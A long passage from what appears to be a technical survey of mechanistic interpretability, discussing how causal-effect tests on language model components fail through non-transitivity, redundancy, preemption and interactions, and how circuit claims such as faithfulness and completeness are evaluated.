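Halpern looked for conditions under which dependence is transitive. Suppose that, in one particular situation, X₂ depends on X₁ and X₃ depends on X₂. His first result is that X₃ also depends on X₁ if there are other values x₁′, x₂′ and x₃′ such that:

1. setting X₁ to x₁′ makes X₂ equal x₂′;
2. setting X₁ to x₁′ and X₂ to x₂′ makes X₃ equal x₃′;
3. x₃′ differs from the actual value of X₃.

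These conditions are necessary and sufficient, but they nearly restate the conclusion, because together they amount to changing X₁, letting X₂ respond, and finding that X₃ has changed. In the four-component network, setting A to any value a makes B equal a and C equal −a, so y stays at 1 and condition 3 fails.

Halpern's other result gives more of an explanation. Dependence carries through whenever two things are true:

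- *Reachability.* For every value that X₂ can take, some value of X₁ produces it.
- *Bottleneck.* Every causal path from X₁ to X₃ goes through X₂.

One of his examples is a student whose A+ gets her into Cornell, which leads her to move to Ithaca. With an A she would have gone to a second university in another city, and with any lower grade she would have gone to a third. Her grade affects where she lives only through the university, and every university in the example has a grade that leads to it, so the A+ caused the move to Ithaca.

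The boulder case has no bottleneck, because the boulder both endangers the hiker directly and prompts him to duck. But a bottleneck alone is not enough. In another of Halpern's examples, from the philosopher Michael McDermott, a dog bites a man's right hand just before he sets off a bomb. He presses the button with his left hand instead, and the bomb explodes. The bite can affect the explosion only through the button press, but all it changes is which hand he uses. He would press the button with or without the bite, so reachability fails.

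A component can affect a later step but not the output even in a single chain with no cancellation. Let A = x, B = 1 + A and y = min(B, 1). On the clean prompt, x is 1, so B is 2 and y is 1. Corrupting A to 0 lowers B to 1 but leaves y at 1, while zero ablation of B lowers y to 0. So A affects B and B affects y, but A does not affect y. This happens because A is replaced with its value on the corrupted prompt, while B is replaced with zero. If B is also patched from the corrupted prompt, it becomes 1, y stays at 1, and both components score 0. Combining ablation and patching results can therefore show a failure of transitivity that a consistent choice of replacement would remove.

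### How often does transitivity fail in real networks?

Mueller concludes that dependences in neural networks will usually not be transitive. His argument has four steps:

1. Either of Halpern's sets of conditions would guarantee transitivity.
2. The first set rarely holds, because many neurons act on B at once and A alone is unlikely to fix its value.
3. The second set rarely holds, because many paths go around any single component.
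4. Researchers should therefore assume that a chain is not transitive unless the component in the middle is a bottleneck.

The claim about A fixing the value of B overlooks that Halpern's conditions apply within one fixed context, which for a network means one prompt. With the prompt fixed, setting A to a given value always produces exactly one value of B, no matter how many other neurons feed into B. The only uncertainty is whether the output changes, and a single patched run shows that. Mueller's reason applies better to reachability, since a neuron that supplies a small part of B's input probably can't push B to every value B could take.

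His argument about paths is stronger. If a layer of *n* neurons lies between A and the output, there are *n* paths between them, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 5 can influence a head in layer 9 through 13³, or 2,197, paths, if a path can pass through any one of the 12 heads in each layer between them or skip the layer. Any particular head in layer 7 is on only 169 of those paths.

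Reachability and a bottleneck are sufficient for transitivity, but Halpern points out that they are not necessary, so the rarity of bottlenecks does not show that transitivity usually fails. Without a bottleneck, effects along different paths may cancel or add up. They add up in the "Mary" task, where the four steering heads act mainly through the name movers. No single name mover is a bottleneck, but patching any one steering head still changed the answer enough for a depth-one scan to find that head. The argument supports agnosticism about transitivity, and Mueller likewise advises treating each edge as a local relationship and drawing no conclusion about two components that no edge connects.

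Mueller suggests that chains would be transitive if the middle node were a bottleneck, such as the entire residual vector at the end of a layer. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009), a paper on explaining database query results, strictly defines a bottleneck as a node that every path from its ancestors to its descendants must pass through. The vectors at all token positions together meet this definition, though the vector at a single position does not, because attention can carry information around it through other positions. Transitivity can fail even with such a bottleneck. Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers, A writes the first, and the output reads only the second. Then A changes the stream and the stream changes the output, but A has no effect on the output. A real attention head is similar, since it can write in only some of the stream's directions.

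Mueller sees no reason to expect bottlenecks among single neurons, heads or sparse autoencoder features, and leaves the search for interpretable ones to future work. Meng and colleagues nearly found a bottleneck in their study of factual recall, but the candidate was a stack of whole MLP layers, which is much coarser than a single interpretable feature. Restoring the lowest-layer states had an effect only if the MLP layers at the last token of the subject could respond.

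### Small effects instead of zero effects

One objection is that the boulder story involves events that either happen or don't, whereas a network's activations are continuous, so exact cancellation would be a coincidence. In practice, a component like A would have a small effect on the output that a careful enough measurement would detect.

Mueller replies that A can still have a strong effect on B, and B on the output, while A has very little effect on the output. Researchers also discard components that score below a threshold, which turns continuous scores back into a yes or a no. If C in the four-component network is −0.9A instead of −A, corrupting A lowers y from 1.1 to 1.0, so A scores 0.1, while B scores 1. A stays in the graph with a threshold of 0.05 but not with one of 0.2.

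Lewis had reached a similar conclusion about graded causes. He defined influence as a pattern in which changing how, when or whether the cause happens changes how, when or whether the effect happens. He noted that influence is not always transitive, because the first event may change the middle event only in ways that don't affect the last.

A lower threshold would often recover these components, which weakens the claim that they are invisible, but it would also recover every other component whose effect is equally small. A researcher needs the local effects to distinguish a component with little influence on anything from one with strong influences that nearly cancel, because both can have the same low score.

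### A succession feature with no visible causes

Mueller tried a local search on a circuit that Marks and colleagues had found automatically. They had grouped passages by what happens inside the language model Pythia-70M as it processes them, and built a sparse feature circuit for each group. In one group, the model continues numbered lists. For example, after a text containing "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2" and "Chapter 3", it predicts "4" when the word "Chapter" appears again. The circuit combines narrow features that copy patterns from earlier in the text with a succession feature in layer 3 attention that promotes the next item in a sequence.

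Like B in the five-component network, the succession feature affected later parts of the model but had no incoming edges. The circuit therefore showed that the model uses succession, but not how the model computes it from the text.

Mueller kept the method and changed the target. Marks and colleagues had scored features by their effect on the negative log-probability of the right next token. He scored them by their effect on the activation of the succession feature itself. With nearly 600,000 features to consider, he estimated the effects from gradients, as in the original work. The new graph contained features and edges that were missing from the old one, including two chains:

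- Features in layer 0 detect particular numbers, features in layer 1 detect sequences of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 detect increasing sequences.
- Features in layer 0 respond to all commas, features in layer 1 only to commas within lists of numbers, and features in layer 2 to both the commas and the items of such lists.

He concluded from this that the feature does compute succession, but mostly for numbers. Marks and colleagues had described the succession features in that layer as general because they also increment letters. But the passages in this group are mainly number sequences, so a graph built from them was unlikely to show how the feature handles letters.

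The study shows that a deeper explanation can exist where an output-based circuit has a gap. It is weak evidence about how often this happens, or why, because it covers one feature in one small model and Mueller labelled the features by hand. He calls it an "anecdote". It also doesn't establish that the missing features cancel at the output, since they may have fallen below the threshold. Both graphs use a node threshold of 0.4, but on different scales. In the original circuit, 0.4 corresponds roughly to cutting the probability of the right token by a third. In the new graph, it is an amount of activation, and how strict that is depends on how active the feature usually is. A fair test would also require lowering the original circuit's threshold to see whether the same features appear.

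The new search scores each feature and edge by its effect on the succession feature, so it still misses influences that cancel before they reach that feature. To find those, a researcher would also have to use the intermediate features as targets.

### Local causes and the size of the graph

Repeating the search for every feature soon produces a graph that is too large to read and takes too much compute to build, because each cause has causes of its own. Mueller's graph already contained features that respond to numbers inside citations of the form "[@3]". These affect the succession feature, but probably only because this group of passages has many such citations. He suggests keeping the local causes that most shorten a description of the behaviour, which would favour the number-list features over the citation features.

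Keeping some local causes is most justified when the goal is to predict what a model will do on new inputs. Suppose a different kind of prompt switches E off in the five-component network. The clean output becomes 2 and corrupting A lowers it to 1, so A, which had no effect on the output for the original prompts, now has as large an effect as any other component. A researcher could have anticipated this from a graph that includes the edge from A to B, but not from one built only from end-to-end scores on the original prompts.

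Mueller therefore recommends searching on more varied text and then testing on data that differs from it in controlled ways. Varied text helps because it can expose a component like A, whose effects cancel on only some prompts, and can push features like the citation detectors below the threshold. But it cannot reveal effects that cancel on every prompt the researcher includes.

Another compromise is to measure edges locally and rank components by the total size of their contributions along all routes, ignoring sign. By this measure, C, D and E in the five-component network each contribute a third of what y receives. C and E receive all their input from B, and B receives all its input from A, so A accounts for two-thirds of the total despite its end-to-end score of 0. This rule produces a larger graph because it also keeps components whose effects cancel on every input, which a researcher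 could leave out and still predict every output correctly.

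## Redundant and interacting components

A component can also score zero because another would produce the same effect if it were missing. Mueller illustrates this with another of Ned Hall's examples, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment and each is enough to break the bottle, this is *overdetermination*, where an effect has several causes that are each sufficient on their own. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, this is *preemption*, where one cause produces the effect and prevents a backup from doing so. In both cases, the bottle still breaks if either throw is removed, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause.

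Mueller writes that in preemption, ablation would find the first cause and miss only the backup. Whether it finds the first cause depends on how much of the effect the backup would replace. If Billy's rock would do 70% as much damage as Suzy's, removing her throw lowers the damage by 30%, so her throw gets a score that is too low but above zero. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) assume in *Slaying the Hydra* that Billy's rock would shatter the bottle just as well, in which case both throws score zero.

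Redundancy can be approximate. Mueller describes two neurons that can each bring a third close to its maximum, so adding the second has almost no effect. Suppose each sends 3 to a neuron that computes tanh, which levels off at 1. With both inputs, the neuron's value is 0.99999. Removing one input lowers it by about half a percent, to 0.995, and removing both lowers it to 0.

A deeper graph has the same problem. Suppose two chains of ten components run side by side, and the output is 1 if either chain delivers a 1. Cutting an edge in one chain leaves the other intact, so all twenty components and all their edges have an end-to-end score of zero. Measuring local effects, which recovered a missed component in the previous section, would recover the edges within each chain. It would still miss the last edge of each, because the output does not change when only one of its inputs does.

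ACDC does a little better because it leaves removed edges corrupted. Once it has dropped one chain, the other becomes necessary and stays in the circuit. The search therefore finds only half of the mechanism, and which half depends on the order of testing. An attribution graph should show both chains if both are active, since its edges measure what each feature contributes rather than the effect of removing it. It would not show a preempted backup, which contributes nothing until the primary component is gone.

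Mueller argues that researchers should not dismiss these missed components as a minor problem. If models encode some phenomena more redundantly than others, one-at-a-time tests will systematically miss particular kinds of component. The more varied text he recommends could also help, since a neuron that detects geography terms and one that detects political terms may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions about countries.

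### Chains, AND gates and OR gates

Noising and denoising fail on different structures, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise running both. In the three networks below, the input x and the output y are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The scores are for patching A alone, and patching B alone gives the same scores.

| Network | Equations | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
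| Chain | A = x, B = A, y = B | 1 | 1 |
| AND | A = x, B = x, y = AB | 1 | 0 |
| OR | A = x, B = x, y = max(A, B) | 0 | 1 |

In the AND network, corrupting A in the clean run (noising) gives 0 × 1 = 0 and destroys the answer, but restoring A in the corrupted run (denoising) gives 1 × 0 = 0 and doesn't recover it. In the OR network, which is like the bottle hit by both rocks at once, corrupting A alone leaves the answer intact, but restoring A alone recovers it. A researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither A nor B matters in the OR network, and one who used only denoising would conclude the same about the AND network.

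The AND and OR networks also have the same causal graph, with one arrow from A to y and one from B to y. Arrows show which components influence which, but not how the influences combine. The equation for y contains that information, but circuit diagrams of any depth usually omit it.

### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out how the two kinds of score are related. Let y(c, r) be the output when the component is in state c and everything that bypasses it is in state r, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Then:

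noising effect = y(1, 1) − y(0, 1)

denoising effect = y(1, 0) − y(0, 0)

The two formulas differ only in the state of the rest of the network. Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction:

interaction = y(1, 1) − y(0, 1) − y(1, 0) + y(0, 0)

So the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. For the three networks in the table:

- **Chain:** 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, and 1 + 0 = 1.
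- **AND:** 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and 0 + 1 = 1.
- **OR:** 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and 1 − 1 = 0.

In each case the second sum matches the noising column. The interaction is positive when the clean state of the rest of the network amplifies the component's effect, and negative when the clean state dampens that effect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the "pure" effect through the component and describe the interaction as something extra that noising includes. This convention comes from mediation analysis and depends on treating the corrupted run as the baseline. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one run over the other as the context for measuring the effect, and someone who wants to know what a component does in normal use may care more about the clean run.

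The interaction is provably the product of how far the component's output moves between the two prompts, how far the bypass moves, and the average curvature of the function from them to the measured output. In the AND network, both moves are 1 and the relevant second derivative of AB is 1, so the interaction is 1. If everything downstream is linear, the interaction is zero.

Noising and denoising should therefore agree when the two prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head in GPT-2 small by both scores and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt only changes a noun from singular to plural, and 0.919 for the "Mary" task when the corrupted prompt swaps the names. It fell to 0.603 on a gender-bias task and to 0.509 on the "Mary" task when the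 corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. With three unrelated names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was only 0.15. Researchers who use nearly identical prompts can therefore get consistent scores without learning anything about interactions.

Transformers compiled from known programs are also an easy test, because their components mostly write to separate parts of the residual stream, so their effects add. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs and found no measurable interaction at any component in 99 of them. ACDC's perfect recovery of the wiring in two compiled transformers is therefore weak evidence about how it handles redundancy.

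### Two rankings of the "Mary" heads

For the "Mary" task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs. Each corrupted prompt had the same template as the clean one but three unrelated names, and they patched each of the 144 heads at every position. The table gives the effects on the logit difference, with each head's rank in brackets:

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
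| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

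Head 9.9 (L9H9 in the paper) does more than any other head to restore the answer in a corrupted run, but corrupting it in a clean run lowers the logit difference very little. Corrupting head 9.6 in a clean run raises the logit difference, even though that head copies the right name.

Denoising ranks only one of the circuit's nine early heads (the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads) in the top 26, the size of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. That one is head 5.5. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26. These heads detect that a name repeats, and no name repeats in the corrupted prompt. Restoring a previous-token head's clean output provides a record of "John" that an induction head could use, but the later name that has to match this record is no longer "John". Each step of this route also depends on another condition, so the route behaves more like a series of AND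 gates than like the simple chain in the table. A researcher who chose nodes by denoising on these prompts would miss the first links of the circuit's longest route.

Noising ranks the heads at the end of the circuit too low. The four backups that behave most like name movers drop from ranks between 4 and 12 to between 15 and 128, but three of them stay in the top 26. Head 9.6 falls out of the top 26 because the ranking uses signed values, and sorting by absolute value would bring it back.

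The denoising effect also varies a lot across prompts, which the averages don't show. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, its standard deviation is larger than its average size.

### Interactions between heads

A head's interaction score covers everything that bypasses it and does not identify which other heads are involved. For that, Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised two heads together:

cross-interaction = effect of noising both − effect of noising A − effect of noising B

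The *cross-interaction* is the change in one head's noising effect once the other is gone. Its sign is easy to misread. The OR network has an *interaction* of −1 but a cross-interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, because each component matters more when the other is missing. The chain and the AND network both have a cross-interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine detection heads had a negative cross-interaction, which is expected if the S-inhibition heads depend on the detection heads. But the result doesn't establish the order, because this measure can't distinguish a chain from an AND gate. The evidence that the detection heads feed the S-inhibition heads still comes from path patching.

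Every pair of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had a positive cross-interaction, but these heads are not backups for each other. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 cut the harm done by negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 by about half, changing their noising effects from −1.25 to −0.62 and from −0.83 to −0.41. The S-inhibition heads seem to guide the negative name movers as well as the ordinary ones. If so, part of the S-inhibition heads' influence cancels at the output, a possibility raised in the previous section.

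Ablating a large group of heads can have effects that the heads' individual scores would not predict. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but ablating only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75, and the drop was larger for the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated. These 118 heads therefore help the model when the circuit is working and push it towards the wrong name when it isn't.

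The effect of ablating a group is the sum of the individual effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more members. A group of 26 heads has about 67 million such interactions. Researchers can measure the total effect by ablating the whole group once, but they can't tell which heads or interactions produce it without testing many more combinations.

### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues discovered the best-known backups while checking whether their circuit omitted any heads. Most groups in it contained several similar heads, so they mean-ablated all three name movers at once to look for others. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the ablated model, heads that had previously contributed only slightly were now the main contributors. The negative name movers also reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them, head 10.7,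 now increased it.

The researchers kept eight of the heads that had taken over and called them backup name movers. Each had to belong to no other group and have an effect above 2%, criteria the researchers describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight attend to "Mary" and copy it, much as the name movers do. Two copy both names equally, one mostly copies "John", and one attends to the second "John" and works against it. The researchers speculated that the backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors models that still work when parts are missing, but they did not test this.

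In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported similar self-repair when they removed whole layers, with later layers compensating. They called this the *hydra effect*, after the monster that regrows its severed heads. Mueller treats both the hydra effect and the backup name movers as preemption.

Self-repair means that a circuit can describe the intact model well and still fail to predict what happens when part of it breaks. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a search for the missing parts. The researcher names a set of primary components, and the method scores every other component by how much its effect grows when the primaries are gone:

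score = size of effect with primaries removed − size of effect with primaries intact

The size of an effect is the change in the model's whole output distribution, so the search doesn't require specifying right or wrong answers. Subtracting the second term distinguishes backups, which become important when another component is removed, from components that are important all the time.

A small example shows why tests on the intact model can fail. Let q be 1 when the primary is present and 0 when it is not, let b be the backup's activation, and let

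y = q + (1 − q)b

When q is 1, y is 1 regardless of b. Ablating the backup then has no effect, and the slope of y with respect to b is zero, so neither ablation nor gradient methods can distinguish the backup from a component with the same activation and no connection to y. When q is 0, y equals b, so the backup determines the whole output.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the "Mary" task with zero ablation. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The method ranked the documented backups with an AUC of 0.941, meaning that a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best attribution method applied to the intact model reached 0.665. To check that removing the name movers was responsible, they instead removed other sets of three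 heads from similar layers whose removal did similar damage. With these sets, the AUC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

However, a rival score computed on the intact model did almost as well. It ranked heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers, and its AUC was 0.93. The example above does not rule this out, because it concerns scores that examine each component alone, while this score compares components with each other. The AUC also makes the result look somewhat better than it is, since only eight of the 141 heads are backups and the top eight contained only four of them.

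A better argument for the method is that the heads it selects do perform the repair. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the top eight heads at their original outputs so they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. Part of self-repair comes from normalization, which rescales the residual stream and amplifies whatever remains after an ablation. When they held this rescaling fixed, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth and the AUC rose to 0.983, so normalization does not account for the result.

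The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to a circuit for repeated sequences worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than simply adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five of them. Across four kinds of mechanism, the rank correlation between the scores and each head's measured contribution to repair averaged only 0.12.

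The list of eight backup heads may need revising. Using activations from the three-name prompts, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how each backup's effect changed after they ablated the name movers. If the four backups that resemble name movers took over when the name movers were removed, their effects should have grown. For three of the four (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), the effect changed by at most 0.02. The fourth, 10.6, gained 0.10. The clearest backup was 10.2, which copies both names and whose effect rose from +0.05 to +0.31. Head 11.2, which mostly copies "John", switched from hurting the answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

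Most of the heads that look like spare name movers barely respond when the name movers are ablated, and some that look different respond strongly. Wang and colleagues may still be right about the three heads, because they measured each head's direct effect on the logits, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured its total effect. A head could write more strongly to the output while later heads offset the change. The two studies also used different ablations. The term "backup" now seems to cover at least two kinds of heads: those that do similar work all the time, and those that compensate when something fails.

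### Pinning the backup in place

Another way to deal with preemption is to stop the backup from responding. In the bottle example, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle. Then the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw has an effect again. Philosophers who study actual causation call the facts held fixed in such a test *witnesses*.

*Slaying the Hydra*, from October 2026, applies this idea to networks. A researcher corrupts a component in a clean run and pins some of the components downstream of it to their clean values, so that they can't compensate. On the "Mary" task, the corrupted prompt replaced the second "John" with a third name. Noising the backup name movers had a larger effect (0.74) than noising the name movers (0.14). After averaging over different choices of which components to pin, the name movers had the larger effect (1.16, compared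 with 0.60 for the backups).

Pinning does not help with overdetermination. If both rocks hit the bottle, holding Billy's rock to what it actually did still breaks the bottle. The alternative is to remove both throws together, which means testing sets of components. There are far too many sets to test them all, so Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues developed a method called JuntaLearner to search for useful ones:

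1. Give every head a score, starting at zero.
2. Draw random sets of heads, favouring those with high scores.
3. Noise all the heads in a set together, optionally pinning some downstream heads, and measure the drop in the logit difference.
4. Use gradients to raise the scores of heads that belong to effective sets.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets, for instance from 20 heads down to 1 in GPT-2 small.

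Starting with large sets makes redundant heads more likely to fall into the same set, where their joint effect shows up. The smaller sets then help distinguish useful heads from those that were only grouped with useful ones. The final ranking uses the gradients collected along the way because the scores do not preserve the sizes of the effects.

The researchers tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in each of three models, with three measures. *Kill* is the damage from ablating the chosen heads, relative to ablating every head. *Faithfulness* is how well the chosen heads perform when the others are ablated. *Net* is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. The figures below average over circuit sizes, with more weight on small circuits:

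| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching, applied to heads | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is only 0.01 ahead of one-at-a-time noising on kill and net and level with it on faithfulness. The tuned version does better, but its settings were chosen using the same scores that the table reports, which favours it. JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is speed on large models. On Llama 3.1 8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for noising every head separately. It was slower on the two smaller models.

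In a separate comparison on the MIB benchmark, JuntaLearner's circuits matched the model's normal behaviour much more closely than Matryoshka Attribution's circuits, which often exceeded the model's own performance. The mean CMD, where 0 is a perfect match, works out at about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution.

Witnesses contributed little to this. The three default settings pin no witnesses, and the change that helped on every model was starting with large sets. Pinning all the eligible heads lowered all three measures on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved net but reduced kill and faithfulness, and the settings with the best net score on each of the five tasks all used pinning.

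Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues have no full explanation for these differences. Pinning likely blocks ordinary influence along with compensation. In the chain A → B → y, noising A while pinning B leaves y unchanged, so A scores zero. Similarly, an S-inhibition head acts through the name movers, so pinning them blocks its main route to the answer. Pinning every later head leaves only the head's direct effect and whatever passes through MLP layers, which is nearly what path patching measures when its receiver is the final residual stream. Pinning therefore works best when the researcher already knows which later components are backups and which are the next step in the chain.

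### Gates in circuits, and the case for overdetermination

If noising misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates, comparing the two should reveal which is which. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this in 2025 to label the edges of circuits in GPT-2 small. They added a third type, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes its own share. They then built one circuit by noising and another by denoising, and sorted the edges:

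- An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate.
- An edge found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate.
- An edge found by both belongs to an ADDER gate.

To check the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same component. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did very little. For ADDER gates, removing two did considerably more damage than removing one. All three results match the definitions.

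On the "Mary" task, the OR gates almost always joined edges from heads with the same function, while the AND gates typically joined edges from heads with different functions. This would make sense if the heads feeding an OR gate are interchangeable and those feeding an AND gate supply different things that the next step needs together. The OR gates also explain why repeated searches can return different circuits, since a search that keeps one arbitrary input to each OR gate may keep a different one next time. Circuits that combined noising and denoising varied less across random seeds.

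The labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER edges will appear only in the larger circuit and look like AND edges. Chen, Zhu and colleagues reduced this risk by giving both circuits the same number of edges, but this is a convention, and a model may not have equally many edges of each kind. The scheme also has no label for components that harm performance. Negative name movers, for example, have a positive interaction, like the components of an AND gate, but for a different reason.

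When Mueller raised the problem in 2024, he acknowledged that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Researchers had found preemption and knew that redundancy was common, but the effects of similar components usually add up, so each component makes a measurable difference that one-at-a-time tests can find. On that view, overdetermination might be a weakness of the method that seldom matters in practice.

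Later work has only partly filled this gap. The OR gates of Chen, Zhu and colleagues are closer to true overdetermination than any example Mueller could cite, but they are in GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters. In the same model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used mean ablation to study the MLP layers behind the "Greater-Than" task. Removing MLP1 lowered the score by 0.374, removing MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The two layers partly compensate for each other, but removing either one alone still has a sizeable effect, so a depth-one scan would find both. In Llama 3.1 8B, JuntaLearner did better when it began with large sets than when it tested heads singly throughout. This suggests that combinations matter in larger models too, but it does not show that any of those heads would have scored zero alone.

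## How circuit claims are tested

Researchers who list important components claim that changing any one of them changes the output. Those who publish a circuit also claim that its components are enough to perform the task, that none are missing, and that the arrows between them are correct. These additional claims are about the components as a group, so scores for single components cannot settle them.

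### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for the "Mary" circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when they mean-ablate every head outside a set C, and let M be the whole model. The symbol ∖ means "without".

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit performs about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of components in C. The circuit and the model should stay similar when both lose the same parts.
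- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is some set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large. Each component should matter in at least one situation.

They explain the need for all three with a toy model that runs two identical chains, C₁ and C₂, and joins them with an OR. Suppose its output is 1 if either chain works and 0 otherwise:

| Claimed circuit | Criterion | Removed set K | Difference | Result |
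|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Faithfulness | none | 1 − 1 = 0 | Pass |
| C₁ | Completeness | C₁ | 1 − 0 = 1 | Fail |
| C₁ and C₂ | Minimality, for v in C₁ | none | 1 − 1 = 0 | No effect yet |
| C₁ and C₂ | Minimality, for v in C₁ | C₂ | 1 − 0 = 1 | Pass |

C₁ alone is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes C₁ from both the claimed circuit and the model, the circuit is empty, while the model still works through C₂. In the last two rows, removing v has no effect until C₂ is removed. If the definition of minimality did not allow K to be removed first, every part of a redundant mechanism would look unnecessary.

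The "Mary" circuit had an F(C) of about 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the model, so it achieves 87% of the model's logit difference. Every component also passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. For some components, the largest effect the researchers found was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Completeness is harder to check because 26 heads have too many subsets to test. Wang and colleagues found small incompleteness scores for random subsets and for whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers. They then built subsets greedily, adding one head at a time to maximize the score, and reached scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). The worst subsets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret them.

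A naive circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, served as a comparison. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, making it more faithful than the full circuit. Random and group removals easily showed that it was incomplete, because the model kept working where the naive circuit failed. Under the greedy search, however, the two circuits did about equally badly. The full circuit therefore describes the model better under random and group removals, but nobody has shown that it does so in the worst case.

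Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" in 23.4% of sentences, up from 0.7%. Inserting "John had a good day" instead gave 0.4%. This supports the claim that the model detects duplicates, but only weakly supports the rest of the circuit. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

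### Testing the arrows

All of these scores come from removing heads. As in the test of the sparse feature circuits, this leaves every connection between the remaining components intact. A star and a four-step chain drawn over the same 26 heads would therefore get the same faithfulness, completeness and minimality scores. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that two heads can each be important even when the connection between them is not.

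The evidence for individual arrows in the "Mary" circuit comes from path patching. Testing the arrows together requires ablating every connection missing from the diagram, including those between heads that are in it. Miller and colleagues did this using average activations at the token positions that the circuit specifies. On the median prompt, the circuit recovered well over 100% of the model's logit difference. In the edge test by a member of Wang and colleagues' team, described earlier, only half of the logit difference remained. That test used activations from other sentences instead of averages, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The 87% found by removing heads does not hold for the edges in either test.

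*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the same circuits in two ways. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges selected for the circuit, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that sends at least one selected edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under source-level evaluation. When the gap is that large, most of the circuit's apparent success depends on edges that the circuit does not include.

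A circuit's diagram usually labels each component with a role, and these labels need their own tests. In causal scrubbing, a researcher replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right. For example, if a component supposedly detects even numbers, its activations on any two even numbers should be interchangeable. The method makes these replacements along separate routes through the network, so it can test the wiring and the labels at once. The full test is often impractical because there are too many routes.

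Published labels can turn out to be inaccurate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Pythia-160M that earlier work had labelled a previous-token head. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A wrong label is a problem in both a list of components and a circuit, but in a circuit it can also undermine the explanation of the next step.

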